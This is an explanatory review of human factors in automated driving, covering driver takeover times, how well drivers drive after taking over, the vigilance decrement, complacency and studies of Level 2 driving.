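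A driver who takes 25 seconds in a calm situation could probably have responded faster, so the slowest times in such experiments do not measure the limit of human ability. The fast averages in urgent experiments can be too low for real driving, because drivers hurry when they see a crashed car right ahead, and a real request may come before anything alarming is visible. In a safety proof, T has to cover the time drivers take in practice, because the car runs out of time whether its driver cannot respond or is still reading.

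### The slow end of the distribution

Even under time pressure, the average takeover time doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. Takeover times can't be negative but have no firm upper limit, so their distribution is right-skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. These pull the mean above the median, the time by which half of the drivers have responded. In 14 studies that reported both, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% higher than the median.

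The young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, which is right-skewed, one driver in 20 takes more than 7.0 seconds, one in 100 more than 9.6 seconds, and one in 1,000 more than 13.8 seconds. About one driver in 125 would not have begun to steer or brake by the end of a ten-second budget, even though that is nearly three times the average. Zhang and colleagues found that a log-normal distribution fit their 520 values better than a symmetrical one.

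These figures depend on the assumed shape of the tail, the part of the curve experimenters know least about. Many of the studies had about 20 participants, too few to observe something that happens once in 100 takeovers.

Conditions that lengthen the average takeover time also tend to widen the spread between drivers. Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. A handheld phone is therefore likely to delay drivers who are already slow by more than it delays the average driver. Engineers can also use the correlation to roughly estimate the spread from the mean. But Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from times beyond the 99.999th percentile, the slowest one in 100,000, and they decline to recommend a safe time budget from their data.

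The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), a summary of Eriksson and Stanton's work, similarly recommends that designers consider the whole range of takeover times.

### Drivers who respond very late or not at all

A driver who never responds has no takeover time, and researchers usually leave such drivers out of the average. Zhang and colleagues note that this happened in some of the experiments they pooled and makes the published means too low. If 19 of 20 drivers respond after three seconds and the last one keeps reading until the simulated crash, the mean takeover time is three seconds, even though 5% of the drivers never took over.

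The time budget also excludes the slowest responses from the data. If a collision is five seconds away, a driver who needs eight seconds to take over crashes first, so that takeover time is never recorded. This is partly why average takeover times are short in experiments with short time budgets.

Failures to respond are also hard to rule out with small groups. Gold and colleagues, for example, analysed 28 drivers. Even if every driver in a group that size responds, the true failure rate could still be as high as 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one driver in 1,000 fails to respond would take about 3,000 independent takeovers without a single failure. For comparison, the 129 studies collected by Zhang and colleagues had 4,556 participants in total.

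Tired drivers are a concern because a Level 3 car gives them little to do. Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a strong urge to sleep, from fatigue, the exhaustion that follows hard mental work or long, monotonous watching. Drowsiness dulls the senses and slows movement, and prolonged fatigue can turn into drowsiness. Zhang and colleagues could not include drowsiness among their factors because the studies often did not record it.

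Zhang and colleagues came closest to studying sleep when they compared drivers who had their eyes closed before the request with alert drivers who had no other task. Closed eyes added 1.19 seconds on average, based on five or fewer studies. This probably understates the delay for a sleeping driver, who has to wake up first. Zhang and colleagues mention sleep itself only as a possible cause of the extreme delays that a meta-analysis of averages cannot capture.

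The log-normal curve describes drivers who all go through the same steps at different speeds, so it can account for a slow reader but not a sleeping driver. If a few drivers sleep through the chime, their response times do not belong to the tail of that curve, and an engineer who extrapolates from alert participants will have no warning of them.

### Simulators and real roads

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Participants in a simulator know they cannot be hurt, and Zhang and colleagues think this could make them slower to respond. The researchers expect simulator studies to show correctly which conditions slow responses, but to measure the response times less reliably.

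Favaro and colleagues list a direct comparison in which drivers without a distracting task took 4.56 seconds to respond to a takeover request in a simulator and 3.08 seconds in a Tesla on a closed track. Both times run until the driver had completed the action, so they are longer than the time to a first input.

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report each disengagement, meaning each time the automation stops driving and a person takes over. According to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), the early reports also had to state how long the driver took to resume control.

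Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, used these reports to calculate an average response time of 0.83 seconds. They found that the distribution of times was stable across companies, though times varied with the type of road and the type of disengagement. The companies differed more once later data were included. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi examined test results from 2014 to 2017, and Liang and colleagues report that these covered 1,143 takeovers by drivers from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

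Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds. One of the four manufacturers averages 3.10 seconds and none averages less than 0.83, so a simple average of the four would be at least 1.40 seconds. The overall average must therefore be weighted toward manufacturers that reported more takeovers, and most of the takeovers must come from drivers near the fast end.

The overall average is less than half of the 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found in their mostly simulated studies. Liang and colleagues take the gap as evidence that response times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. But the people in the real cars were also test drivers, and Favaro and colleagues explain that California's rules require test drivers to monitor the car at all times and be ready to take control immediately. A test driver expects the automation to fail and has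 seen it fail before, whereas a Level 3 customer may be reading and may never have received an urgent request.

The model by Zhang and colleagues gives some idea of how much of the gap comes from the job. For a Level 2 driver with no visual task and nothing in the hands, who hears a request in an urgent situation, it predicts

ln(time) = 1.0620 − 0.2129 − 0.4658 = 0.3833,

which is 1.47 seconds. This is already close to the 1.14 seconds from California, although the prediction comes almost entirely from simulators. Practice could account for the rest, since drivers in the experiments were about a second faster the second time and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. The California figures are therefore good evidence about how quickly a professional who is watching the road takes over, but poor evidence about a driver who has been reading for half an hour.

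## How well do people drive just after taking over?

Takeover time measures how quickly a driver responds, so it can be short even if the car then swerves into the next lane. Early experiments found that a quick response can come with poor driving. Venturer's *Literature Review of Handover Issues*, written for a British driverless-car project, describes a 2009 experiment by Merat and Jamson in which drivers responded to the handover signal immediately but braked less effectively than in manual driving. Louw, a driving researcher, recounts a 2012 experiment by Merat and others in which drivers played a spoken game of Twenty Questions before a critical event ahead. The game did not delay the start of their lane change, but it made them worse at quickly slowing to a safe speed. It left their eyes and hands free, so it must have taken up their attention.

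### Out of the loop

Researchers usually attribute these results to the driver being out of the loop, an idea Louw credits to a 1995 paper by Endsley and Kiris. A person driving by hand constantly makes small corrections and sees their effects, which forces them to keep track of the road. When the automation makes the corrections, the driver has much less reason to watch.

The driver then loses situational awareness. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) describes this as how well a driver perceives and understands the surroundings and projects how they will change. For the driver approaching roadworks, that means seeing a van in the mirror, realising that it is faster, and expecting it to be alongside in three seconds. The driver can see the van in one glance but needs longer to judge its speed, and may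 already be steering by then.

*Towards Standardized Metrics for Measuring Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reviews 71 papers and divides a takeover into three stages. In the first, drivers act intuitively and can have their hands and feet ready before they are fully aware of the situation. According to *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), Zeeb and others showed in 2015 and 2016 that takeover time alone does not describe how safe a takeover is, because safety also depends on how busy the driver's eyes and mind are and how well the driver understands the situation.

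A driver who is "out of the loop" may have lost physical control of the car, lost track of the situation, or both. Someone can have both hands on the wheel and be daydreaming, or have no hands on it and be following the traffic closely. Louw, Merat and Jamson (2014), in *Engaging with highly automated driving*, pointed out that researchers often used the concept to explain poor takeovers, although no study of Level 2 failures had compared the two kinds of loss. Keeping the driver's hands on the wheel should help if the problem is mostly physical, but may not if it is mostly mental.

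### Measuring the quality of a takeover

Researchers judge a takeover by how the car moves afterwards. The table lists the most common measures. The last column gives the thresholds Wang and Zhou used to select events for closer inspection in their study of takeovers on real roads.

| Measure | Unit | What it describes | Level that prompted a closer look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time-to-collision | seconds | How close the car came to hitting the vehicle ahead | Below 2 s |
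| Maximum deceleration | m/s² | How hard the car braked | Above 5 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | m/s² | How sharply the car changed direction | Above 4.9 m/s², for braking and steering combined |
| Lane deviation | metres | How far the car strayed from the middle of its lane | Above 0.85 m |
| Crash rate | % of takeovers | How often the takeover ended in a collision | None |

Time-to-collision is the gap between two cars divided by their closing speed. A car 30 metres behind another and 10 metres per second faster has a time-to-collision of three seconds. The lowest value after the takeover is how close, in time, the two cars came to crashing.

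Some of these measures are ambiguous. A driver who brakes at 6 m/s² may have noticed the danger late, or may have noticed it in good time and chosen to be cautious. Wang and Zhou therefore compare the braking they recorded with the minimum needed to avoid a collision, which is the closing speed squared divided by twice the gap. In the example above, that is 100 / 60, or about 1.7 m/s². The drivers in their data generally braked harder than this. Liang, Kästle and colleagues point out that hard braking also forces the car behind to react.

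Crashes are unambiguous but rare, so experimenters need many participants or a very demanding scenario to observe enough of them. Many experimenters do not measure takeover quality at all. Cao and colleagues read 107 papers in full for their review and discarded 21 for lacking an objective measure of quality, but only seven for not measuring takeover time.

### What makes a takeover worse

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2020) combines 51 experiments from 48 articles, selected from 8,446. It covers the timing and quality of takeovers from Level 3 automation only.

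Non-driving tasks made takeovers worse, particularly when they used the same mental and physical resources as driving. Reading a message, for example, requires the driver's eyes, while listening to a podcast leaves them free for the road. Weaver and DeLucia found only weak evidence that drivers perform worse when they have less time to take over. The information that experimental cars gave drivers to help them during the takeover had no effect on performance.

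The weak result for time budgets is surprising, because a driver with a shorter budget has less time to correct a mistake. In the BMW experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers with the shorter budget also generally drove worse.

Giving drivers more time to take over may help only up to a point. In a 2026 review, Liang and colleagues propose that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows, improving as the budget approaches what the driver needs and declining when it is much longer. They offer the curve as a starting point for research and did not fit it to data. Their "outcome" includes both safety and how drivers felt about the takeover.

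Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, calculated effect sizes for non-driving tasks, but only on takeover time. As in the earlier reviews, having to put something down delayed drivers more (by 0.63 standard deviations) than doing a visual task did (0.33). Shi and Bengler warn against drawing conclusions about takeover quality from these numbers, because many studies report reaction times but don't systematically report how people then drove.

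Liang, Kästle and colleagues tested whether the speed and quality of a takeover depend on the same things. Fifty-seven drivers each took over nine times in a simulator, on a two-lane motorway with a speed limit of 100 km/h. The request came seven seconds, or about 194 metres at that speed, before the car would have reached a collision ahead, and the driver had to change lanes to get past. The researchers varied the traffic (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) and a memory task. In the memory task, drivers watched a blue box move around a screen and pressed a button when its position matched the one a set number of steps earlier.

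The researchers used questionnaires and eye tracking to measure each driver's situational awareness and spare capacity, which is the driver's ability minus what the situation demands. A driver who copes easily on an empty road may have no spare capacity left in dense traffic. The researchers then used a machine-learning model to predict how each takeover would go, first from the driver's age, experience and driving style, and then with awareness or spare capacity added.

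Drivers with more situational awareness responded faster, especially in their most reflex-like reactions, but spare mental capacity had more overall influence on takeover quality. This fits the Twenty Questions result, in which mental load didn't change response time but made the driving afterward worse. Together, these findings suggest that a car could get its driver to respond sooner without improving how they drive.

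This evidence is weaker than a direct comparison because the model estimates associations, and the same drivers gave some of the ratings of awareness, capacity and quality just after the same takeover. The car also drove itself for only 30 to 60 seconds before each request, which poorly represents a long motorway journey.

### How long the effects last

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) used a driving simulator to try to measure how long drivers take to recover. The automation sometimes switched off at regular intervals and sometimes after the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time. They recorded how the car moved and where the driver looked.

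Drivers took about 15 seconds to resume control by both kinds of measurement, but they took longer to steer steadily. According to Venturer, drivers travelling at 70 mph needed 35 to 40 seconds before they kept the car steady in its lane, regardless of how the handover came about. At that speed a car covers about 470 metres in 15 seconds, and between 1,100 and 1,250 metres in 35 to 40 seconds.

With a ten-second time budget, a driver who needs 35 seconds to settle will finish the emergency manoeuvre before their steering is back to normal. A safety proof therefore can't use a model of ordinary manual driving for those ten seconds. But a car can wander a little more than usual and still stay well inside its lane, so the 35 to 40 seconds that steering takes to settle is a poor estimate of how long a driver remains dangerous.

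Later road data also show that steering takes longer to settle than braking. Wang and Zhou found that braking rises sharply when the driver takes over and soon declines, while steering activity stays high for several seconds. But their recordings stop ten seconds after each handover, which is too short to test the estimate of 35 to 40 seconds. Their drivers were also supposed to be supervising the car before they took over.

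### Takeovers on real roads

The data come from ADAS-TO, Wang and Zhou's collection of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each recording runs from ten seconds before the automation switched off to ten seconds after, and combines video of the road with the car's speed, its distance to the vehicle ahead and the driver's use of the pedals and steering wheel. Some of the cars drove with openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners can add to an existing car, but in about two-thirds of the recordings the manufacturer's own system was driving. Wang and Zhou recorded some of the drives themselves around Tampa, Florida, and openpilot users contributed others.

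Most takeovers on the road are routine: the driver switches the automation off to turn at a junction, change lanes or stop at a red light, not to deal with an emergency. Wang and Zhou removed these routine cases, along with unclear ones, and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver carried on in the lane or behind another car. The sorting involved judgement, and when team members relabelled 325 recordings without seeing the earlier labels, the two sets of labels agreed in 79% of cases.

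In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off. The median gap was 0.08 seconds. In many cars, pressing the brake switches the automation off, so this order partly reflects how the cars are built. It still confirms that the switch-off is a poor marker for the start of a takeover when the driver steps in without a request.

The danger often kept growing after the driver took control. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time-to-collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

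Time-to-collision can keep falling for 1.2 seconds even when a driver brakes immediately, so the 1.2 seconds isn't necessarily the time drivers need to understand the situation. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind a slower one and closing at 10 metres per second when its driver starts braking steadily at 2.5 m/s². The car stops gaining after four seconds, when it is still 10 metres behind. But the time-to-collision first falls from 3.0 to about 2.8 seconds, reaching its minimum 1.2 seconds after the braking begins. It can rise only once the deceleration exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap, which is 3.3 m/s² at the start of this example and drops as the car slows. Wang and Zhou stress that the 1.2 seconds is the low point of an average curve, not anyone's reaction time.

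The figure of 78.5% has a similar problem. Drivers tend to step in when a gap is closing, so the seconds after a takeover would often be worse than the seconds before, whoever was driving. The data don't include a comparison with an attentive person driving by hand throughout the same moments, so they can't show whether being out of the loop made things worse. Wang and Zhou also say that they cannot tell what would have happened if the automation had stayed on. A safety assessment still has to cover the time after the driver takes over, because in most of these approaches the margin was narrowest then.

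Few of the takeovers came close to a crash. When the car was gaining on another, the median minimum time-to-collision fell from 12.8 seconds before the takeover to 8.7 seconds after it, which is still comfortable. In the 2,031 closing cases, half of the conflicts ended within about 2.1 seconds, meaning that the time-to-collision returned to its earlier level or the car stopped gaining. About a quarter were still unresolved after five seconds. These estimates assume that conflicts that could not be followed to the end, for example because the car lost track of the vehicle ahead, would have ended like the rest.

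Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 of the more serious takeovers, selected for small margins, violent movements or strong reactions. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 40% of those 323 cases, the time-to-collision after the takeover fell below two seconds, and in 17% the driver braked harder than 5 m/s². In 97 of the 323, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but missing, late or wrong in the car's recorded data. Wang and Zhou do not claim to know whether a sensor or the software was at fault, but a driver in such a case may have to notice the danger unaided.

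These were Level 2 systems, and many of the drivers intervened without being asked, so the recordings give little indication of how well a Level 3 driver copes when asked to take over while reading a book.

Wang and Zhou also fitted a formula for how people brake after taking over, using 822 cases in which the driver followed the same vehicle for at least five seconds. It depends on looming, the closing speed divided by the gap. Leaving out a short delay, the formula is

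braking = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^−0.22 × looming,

where v is the car's speed in metres per second and s is the gap in metres. At 30 metres per second, with a gap of 50 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, looming is 0.1 and the modelled driver brakes at about 1.7 m/s². If the gap is only 25 metres, looming doubles and the braking rises to about 3.9 m/s².

The researchers tested the formula on drivers whose data they had not used to fit it. Over five seconds, its median error in the gap to the vehicle ahead was 1.34 metres when they supplied that vehicle's actual movements, and 1.84 metres when the formula used a prediction of them. A safety proof with a human backup needs this kind of driver model, and this one is based on real people driving on real roads, unlike the simulated driver of Hajnorouzi and colleagues. But it describes the average response of drivers who did respond,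 and a proof also has to cover the driver who brakes much too gently.

### Looking at the obstacle and still hitting it

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers to find out how to keep people engaged while they supervise highly reliable but imperfect automation. They were worried about what human-factors researchers call the irony of automation. As automation improves, drivers pay less attention to it and to the traffic, so they are less able to take over when it fails.

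After 30 minutes of driving, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. The car also reminded drivers who stopped supervising, and these reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%.

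Victor and colleagues explain these crashes by what the drivers expected. After half an hour in which the car had handled everything, a driver could see a stationary car ahead and assume that the automation would deal with it too. The simplest out-of-the-loop account does not explain the crashes, because the drivers had seen the obstacle and were holding the wheel. In terms of situational awareness, they perceived the obstacle correctly but wrongly predicted what their own car would do. Victor and colleagues conclude that being engaged means understanding that one has to act, and that drivers can look at the danger and hold the wheel without understanding this.

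There are two reasons to be careful with the 28%. It combines the stationary car with the garbage bag, and a driver might reasonably think it safer to run over a bag than to swerve around it. Participants on a test track may also assume that nobody would let them get hurt. But neither reason does much to explain why someone would drive into a stationary car in plain view.

Safe-D, a US road-safety research programme, reports a similar pattern in a test-track experiment with 36 participants. The experimenters made the car appear to drive itself. When it braked or steered to avoid a box in its lane, most drivers glanced at the box but did not intervene or get ready to. The few who intervened did so safely. The others were not wrong to trust the car, since it avoided the box without their help, but they had come to trust it after only a short drive. A driver who is waiting for the car to act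 also looks much the same as one who is ready to take over.

The drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiments got no takeover request, which would at least have told them that the car was not going to handle the obstacle. They had to work this out in the few seconds before the impact. Victor and colleagues recommend that manufacturers either design automation that does not rely on the driver or make it completely clear to the driver that it does.

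## How reliably do people notice a failure when no request comes?

A Level 2 driver often has to notice a failure unaided. Psychologists have studied this kind of watching since the Second World War, when British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the US National Academies' book *Workload Transition*, reports that these trained and motivated observers missed more blips the longer they watched.

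### Mackworth's clock

The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his results in 1948. In his test, described in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022), participants watched a six-inch pointer move around a plain white surface, one step every second. They had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or once in every 100 movements on average.

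Participants watched for one hour, for two hours, or for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them. According to the National Academies chapter, accuracy fell by about 10% after 30 minutes and then declined more slowly for the rest of the two hours. Researchers later found the same pattern, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks. At least half of the loss comes in the first 15 minutes.

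Mackworth also varied the conditions. Shalev reports that participants who took a break after the first half-hour recovered completely. Another group had to listen for a telephone message while watching the clock, and did worse overall. When the message came after an hour, encouraging them to try harder, their performance rose sharply. A third group also saw a display of an aircraft flying into a supposed danger zone, where Mackworth had told them to expect more signals. This made no difference, so knowing that a period was important did not help them watch better.

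### Why detection falls

One explanation for the decline in detection is that watching uses up mental resources faster than the watcher can replace them. Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) defend it in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, noting that people rate these apparently easy tasks as demanding and feel more stressed afterwards. Ultrasound measurements also show blood flow in the brain slowing as detection declines.

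The other explanation is that the task demands too little. In *Underload on the Road*, a review of 20 studies of driver vigilance in partly automated cars, McWilliams and Ward (2021) describe drivers with so little to do that their attention drifts to other thoughts, perhaps to ward off boredom. In one of the experiments, drivers felt less engaged after a drive than before it, and engagement fell more among those who had used automation. In another, drivers reported more mind wandering after automated driving than after manual driving.

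Mackworth's results do not settle whether attention declines because mental resources run out or because people get bored. If resources ran out, it is hard to see how a telephone call could restore them in a moment. If boredom were the only cause, having to listen for the call should have helped, but it made people worse. The two accounts also overlap, because McWilliams and Ward use "passive fatigue" to mean that paying attention to an undemanding task still drains the resources needed for it.

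The difference matters to a car designer, who should give a bored driver more to do and a depleted driver less. The evidence on task complexity is mixed. According to the National Academies chapter, people who watched three displays at once began to miss signals sooner than people who watched one. But in experiments with 6 to 36 sources of signals, detection hardly declined over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout.

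### Missing what seldom happens

Watchers also miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare, however long they have been on duty. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, offers one reason. It distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a signal from the background, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before responding.

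Suppose a driver's impression that something is wrong can be expressed as a single number. When the car is working properly, the number averages 0, and when it is failing, it averages 3. In both cases it varies with a standard deviation of 1. If a fraction p of all the moments the driver judges are failures, the driver makes the fewest mistakes by intervening only when the number exceeds

threshold = 1.5 + ln((1 − p)/p) / 3.

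| How often a judged moment is a failure | Threshold | Failures noticed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.23 | 78% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 3.03 | 49% | 0.12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.80 | 21% | 0.007% |

The driver's eyesight and judgement are the same in every row. As failures become rarer, something that looks wrong is more likely to be a false alarm, so a driver who wants to be right as often as possible ignores more of these signs. The example treats a missed failure and a needless intervention as equally bad. If missing a failure were about 1,000 times worse, the driver in the last row should use the first row's threshold and would notice 93% of failures. But most drivers have never experienced a missed failure, while they have often seen the car handle something that looked alarming.

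In practice, people on watch seem to adjust how much evidence they need before they respond. False alarms decline during a watch along with correct detections. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in many experiments people stayed as alert as before but became more reluctant to respond, perhaps because they had learned how rare the signals were. Their ability to tell signals from other events seems to decline only in very demanding tasks, for example when signals are hard to distinguish or events come quickly.

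Early experience also has a lasting effect. People who first practised with frequent signals later detected more signals than people who first practised with rare ones, whatever the signal rate was by then. A new owner of a reliable car is like the people who practised with rare signals, since the first weeks may pass without a failure.

### Watching an automated car

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether the vigilance decrement appears in an automated car by asking people to monitor the road during a 40-minute simulated drive. According to *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, the 22 participants were young adults who judged whether vehicles stopped at intersections were in safe positions. The simulated automation could not detect vehicles in dangerous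 positions, so participants pressed a button on the steering wheel when they saw one.

By the end of the drive, Greenlee and colleagues' participants were spotting 30% fewer hazards than when they started, and their responses had generally slowed. Afterwards, they described the monitoring as difficult and stressful.

The same researchers then tested 60 licensed drivers with a similar task. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that accuracy fell by between 7% and 21% over 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes, drivers detected at best about 88% of hazards, missing roughly one in eight. This initial miss rate may matter more for a safety proof than the decline, because it makes drivers unreliable monitors even if their accuracy never falls.

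Both experiments lack a group that drove by hand, so they cannot show whether automation caused the decline. Greenlee and colleagues made that comparison in a 2022 experiment. *Mind the road*, a more recent simulator study that recorded drivers' brain activity, reports that false alarms and sensitivity in the 2022 experiment worsened over time in the automated car but not in manual driving. *Mind the road* found a weaker effect in its own data. Neither time nor driving mode had a clear overall effect on how quickly drivers detected hazards, but responses became slightly slower over time in the automated car and stayed about the same in manual driving.

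The hazard task also makes the percentages poor estimates of how many failures a driver would miss in a production car, though they are good evidence that detection falls during an automated drive. Drivers had to make a fine judgement about the position of a parked vehicle, which is much harder than seeing a lorry stopped across the lane. They responded by pressing a button instead of steering or braking.

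### Complacency and the leftover tasks

Patricia DeLucia, a researcher, suggests that drivers may become complacent as they get used to the car doing the driving. Complacency here means checking a machine less often than its reliability justifies, because it has worked well so far. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. Participants whose system was always equally reliable noticed fewer of its failures than participants whose system varied between high and low reliability. When watching the gauges was their only job, people missed very few failures.

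Complacency and the vigilance decrement need different remedies. Rest restores a tired observer's vigilance, as it did for Mackworth's participants, but a driver who trusts the car too much will still do so after a break.

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains why good automation makes this hard to avoid. It is the source of the irony that Victor and colleagues had in mind in their test-track experiments. Bainbridge, writing about industrial plants, observed that designers automate a job because they think a machine can do it better than an operator. They then ask the same operator to check that the machine is doing it properly and to take over whatever the designers could not automate. These leftover tasks are an arbitrary collection, not chosen to suit people's abilities.

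Bainbridge's argument has several steps:

1. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who only watches becomes worse at controlling the plant by hand.
2. The machine fails mainly in unusual conditions, so the operator takes over when the job is harder than normal and requires more skill than before.
3. Even a well-motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens, a limit she took from Mackworth's work.
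4. An alarm could do the watching, but someone would then have to notice when the alarm fails.

Lisanne Bainbridge concluded in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that the most successful automated systems, which least often need people to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training. But most owners of Level 2 cars receive no training beyond the manual and perhaps a demonstration by the dealer.

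In their meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) looked for Bainbridge's trade-off across 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A task has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine has a higher degree of automation if it does more of the work at a given stage or takes over later stages.

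More automation clearly improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload while it worked. When it failed, people with more automation performed worse and had less situation awareness. These losses were most likely once automation moved from helping people analyse information to choosing the action for them. In a car, that is roughly the difference between a warning that the gap ahead is closing and a system that decides to brake. A Level 2 car is well past that boundary.

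Onnasch and colleagues combined the 18 experiments, which come from various kinds of work, by whether each effect was statistically significant. The result shows the direction of the trade-off, but an engineer can't use it to work out how many more failures a driver will miss at Level 2 than with a warning system.

### What drivers do with partial automation

On real roads, researchers can seldom make a car fail without warning, because someone might be hurt. Instead, they measure how hard drivers seem to be working, where they look and what else they do. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies comparing Level 2 with manual driving, 19 on real roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total.

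Each result is a standardised mean change, the difference between the two conditions measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the table, a positive number means more of the behaviour at Level 2.

| What changed at Level 2 | Size of the change | Range of uncertainty (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | −0.04 | −0.15 to 0.08 |
| Looking at things unrelated to driving, and less at the road | 0.51 | 0.29 to 0.73 |
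| Non-driving tasks, all studies | 0.28 | 0.05 to 0.51 |
| Non-driving tasks, simulators only | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.03 |
| Non-driving tasks, real roads only | 0.11 | −0.07 to 0.29 |

Supervising the car was about as demanding as driving it. This fits poorly with both explanations of the vigilance decrement, since one attributes it to a heavy load and the other to a light one. But the results varied by measure, and workload was slightly higher at Level 2 in the behavioural tests, in which drivers usually responded to a repeated signal. Biondi has argued elsewhere that slow responses in such tests can also result from too little workload, so even this small difference is hard to interpret.

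The evidence that drivers look away from the road more at Level 2 is stronger. The increase did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads, and Vasta and Biondi found no sign that journals had favoured positive results. Glances at the instrument panel explain only part of the increase, because drivers also looked more at other places off the road.

The results for non-driving tasks are much less certain. The large effect in simulators comes from only three groups of participants, and the statistical check suggests that studies without an effect were not published. On real roads, the effect was small enough to be due to chance. But in many of the road studies, a researcher sat in the car or restricted phone use, which would discourage most people from reading their messages.

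Studies that leave drivers alone with the car for weeks or months avoid this problem, and Vasta and Biondi summarise four of them:

- Reagan and others followed ten drivers for four weeks. Level 2 made no overall difference to non-driving tasks, but drivers handled their phones more in the later part of the period and not in the earlier part.
- Dunn and others studied a group of 30 and a group of 120. At Level 2, the smaller group looked away from the road more and did more visual or manual tasks. The larger group did neither.
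- Noble and others collected up to a year of data from 19 drivers. With automation on, drivers looked away more often and for longer in total, and were more likely to browse on their phones.
- Cooper and others studied 30 drivers for six to eight weeks and found no difference in non-driving tasks between prescribed Level 2 and prescribed manual driving. Drivers did fewer such tasks when they could choose for themselves whether to use the automation.

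Experience may explain some of this disagreement. In two other studies, only drivers who already knew Level 2 systems did more non-driving tasks with the automation on. Vasta and Biondi connect this with Dunn and colleagues' idea that drivers come to trust the automation too much as they gain experience with it. If so, an experiment with first-time users will underestimate how much regular users look away. But two studies are limited evidence, and experienced users may differ from newcomers in other ways. For example, people who like to use their phones may be more likely to buy such a car.

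The length of a drive also seems to matter. In *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues had people drive four production cars, including a Tesla Model 3. According to Vasta and Biondi, the 71 participants drove for 160 minutes. They responded to a detection task equally fast overall at Level 2 and in manual driving, but their responses slowed more quickly over time at Level 2. Slower responses to a test signal do not show that drivers would miss a failure of the car.

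### Do the laboratory tasks exaggerate the problem?

Watching a clock hand is very different from driving, where the scene changes constantly and the driver's own life is at stake. Cabrall (2016) compared the two literatures and found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks researchers use to study vigilance in driving. Simulator and road experiments also differed considerably in their instructions and conditions. On this view, researchers cannot apply the decline that Mackworth measured to motorists.

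Some evidence supports the objection. Tasks with many sources of signals produced little or no decline, and a motorway has many things to watch. Real dangers may also be easier to notice than laboratory signals. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues, 2016), drivers did visual tasks of various lengths before seeing a hazardous or harmless road scene. The time they had spent looking away did not affect how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard. Glaser and colleagues conclude that a hazard straight ahead captures attention automatically.

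That conclusion applies only to drivers who have looked up again, and Glaser's participants just had to press a button. In Victor and colleagues' test-track experiments, 28% of drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle, so a hazard can capture someone's attention without making them act. Many failures are also less conspicuous than a stopped car. When a lane-keeping system lets the car drift towards a barrier, for instance, nothing new appears in the driver's view.

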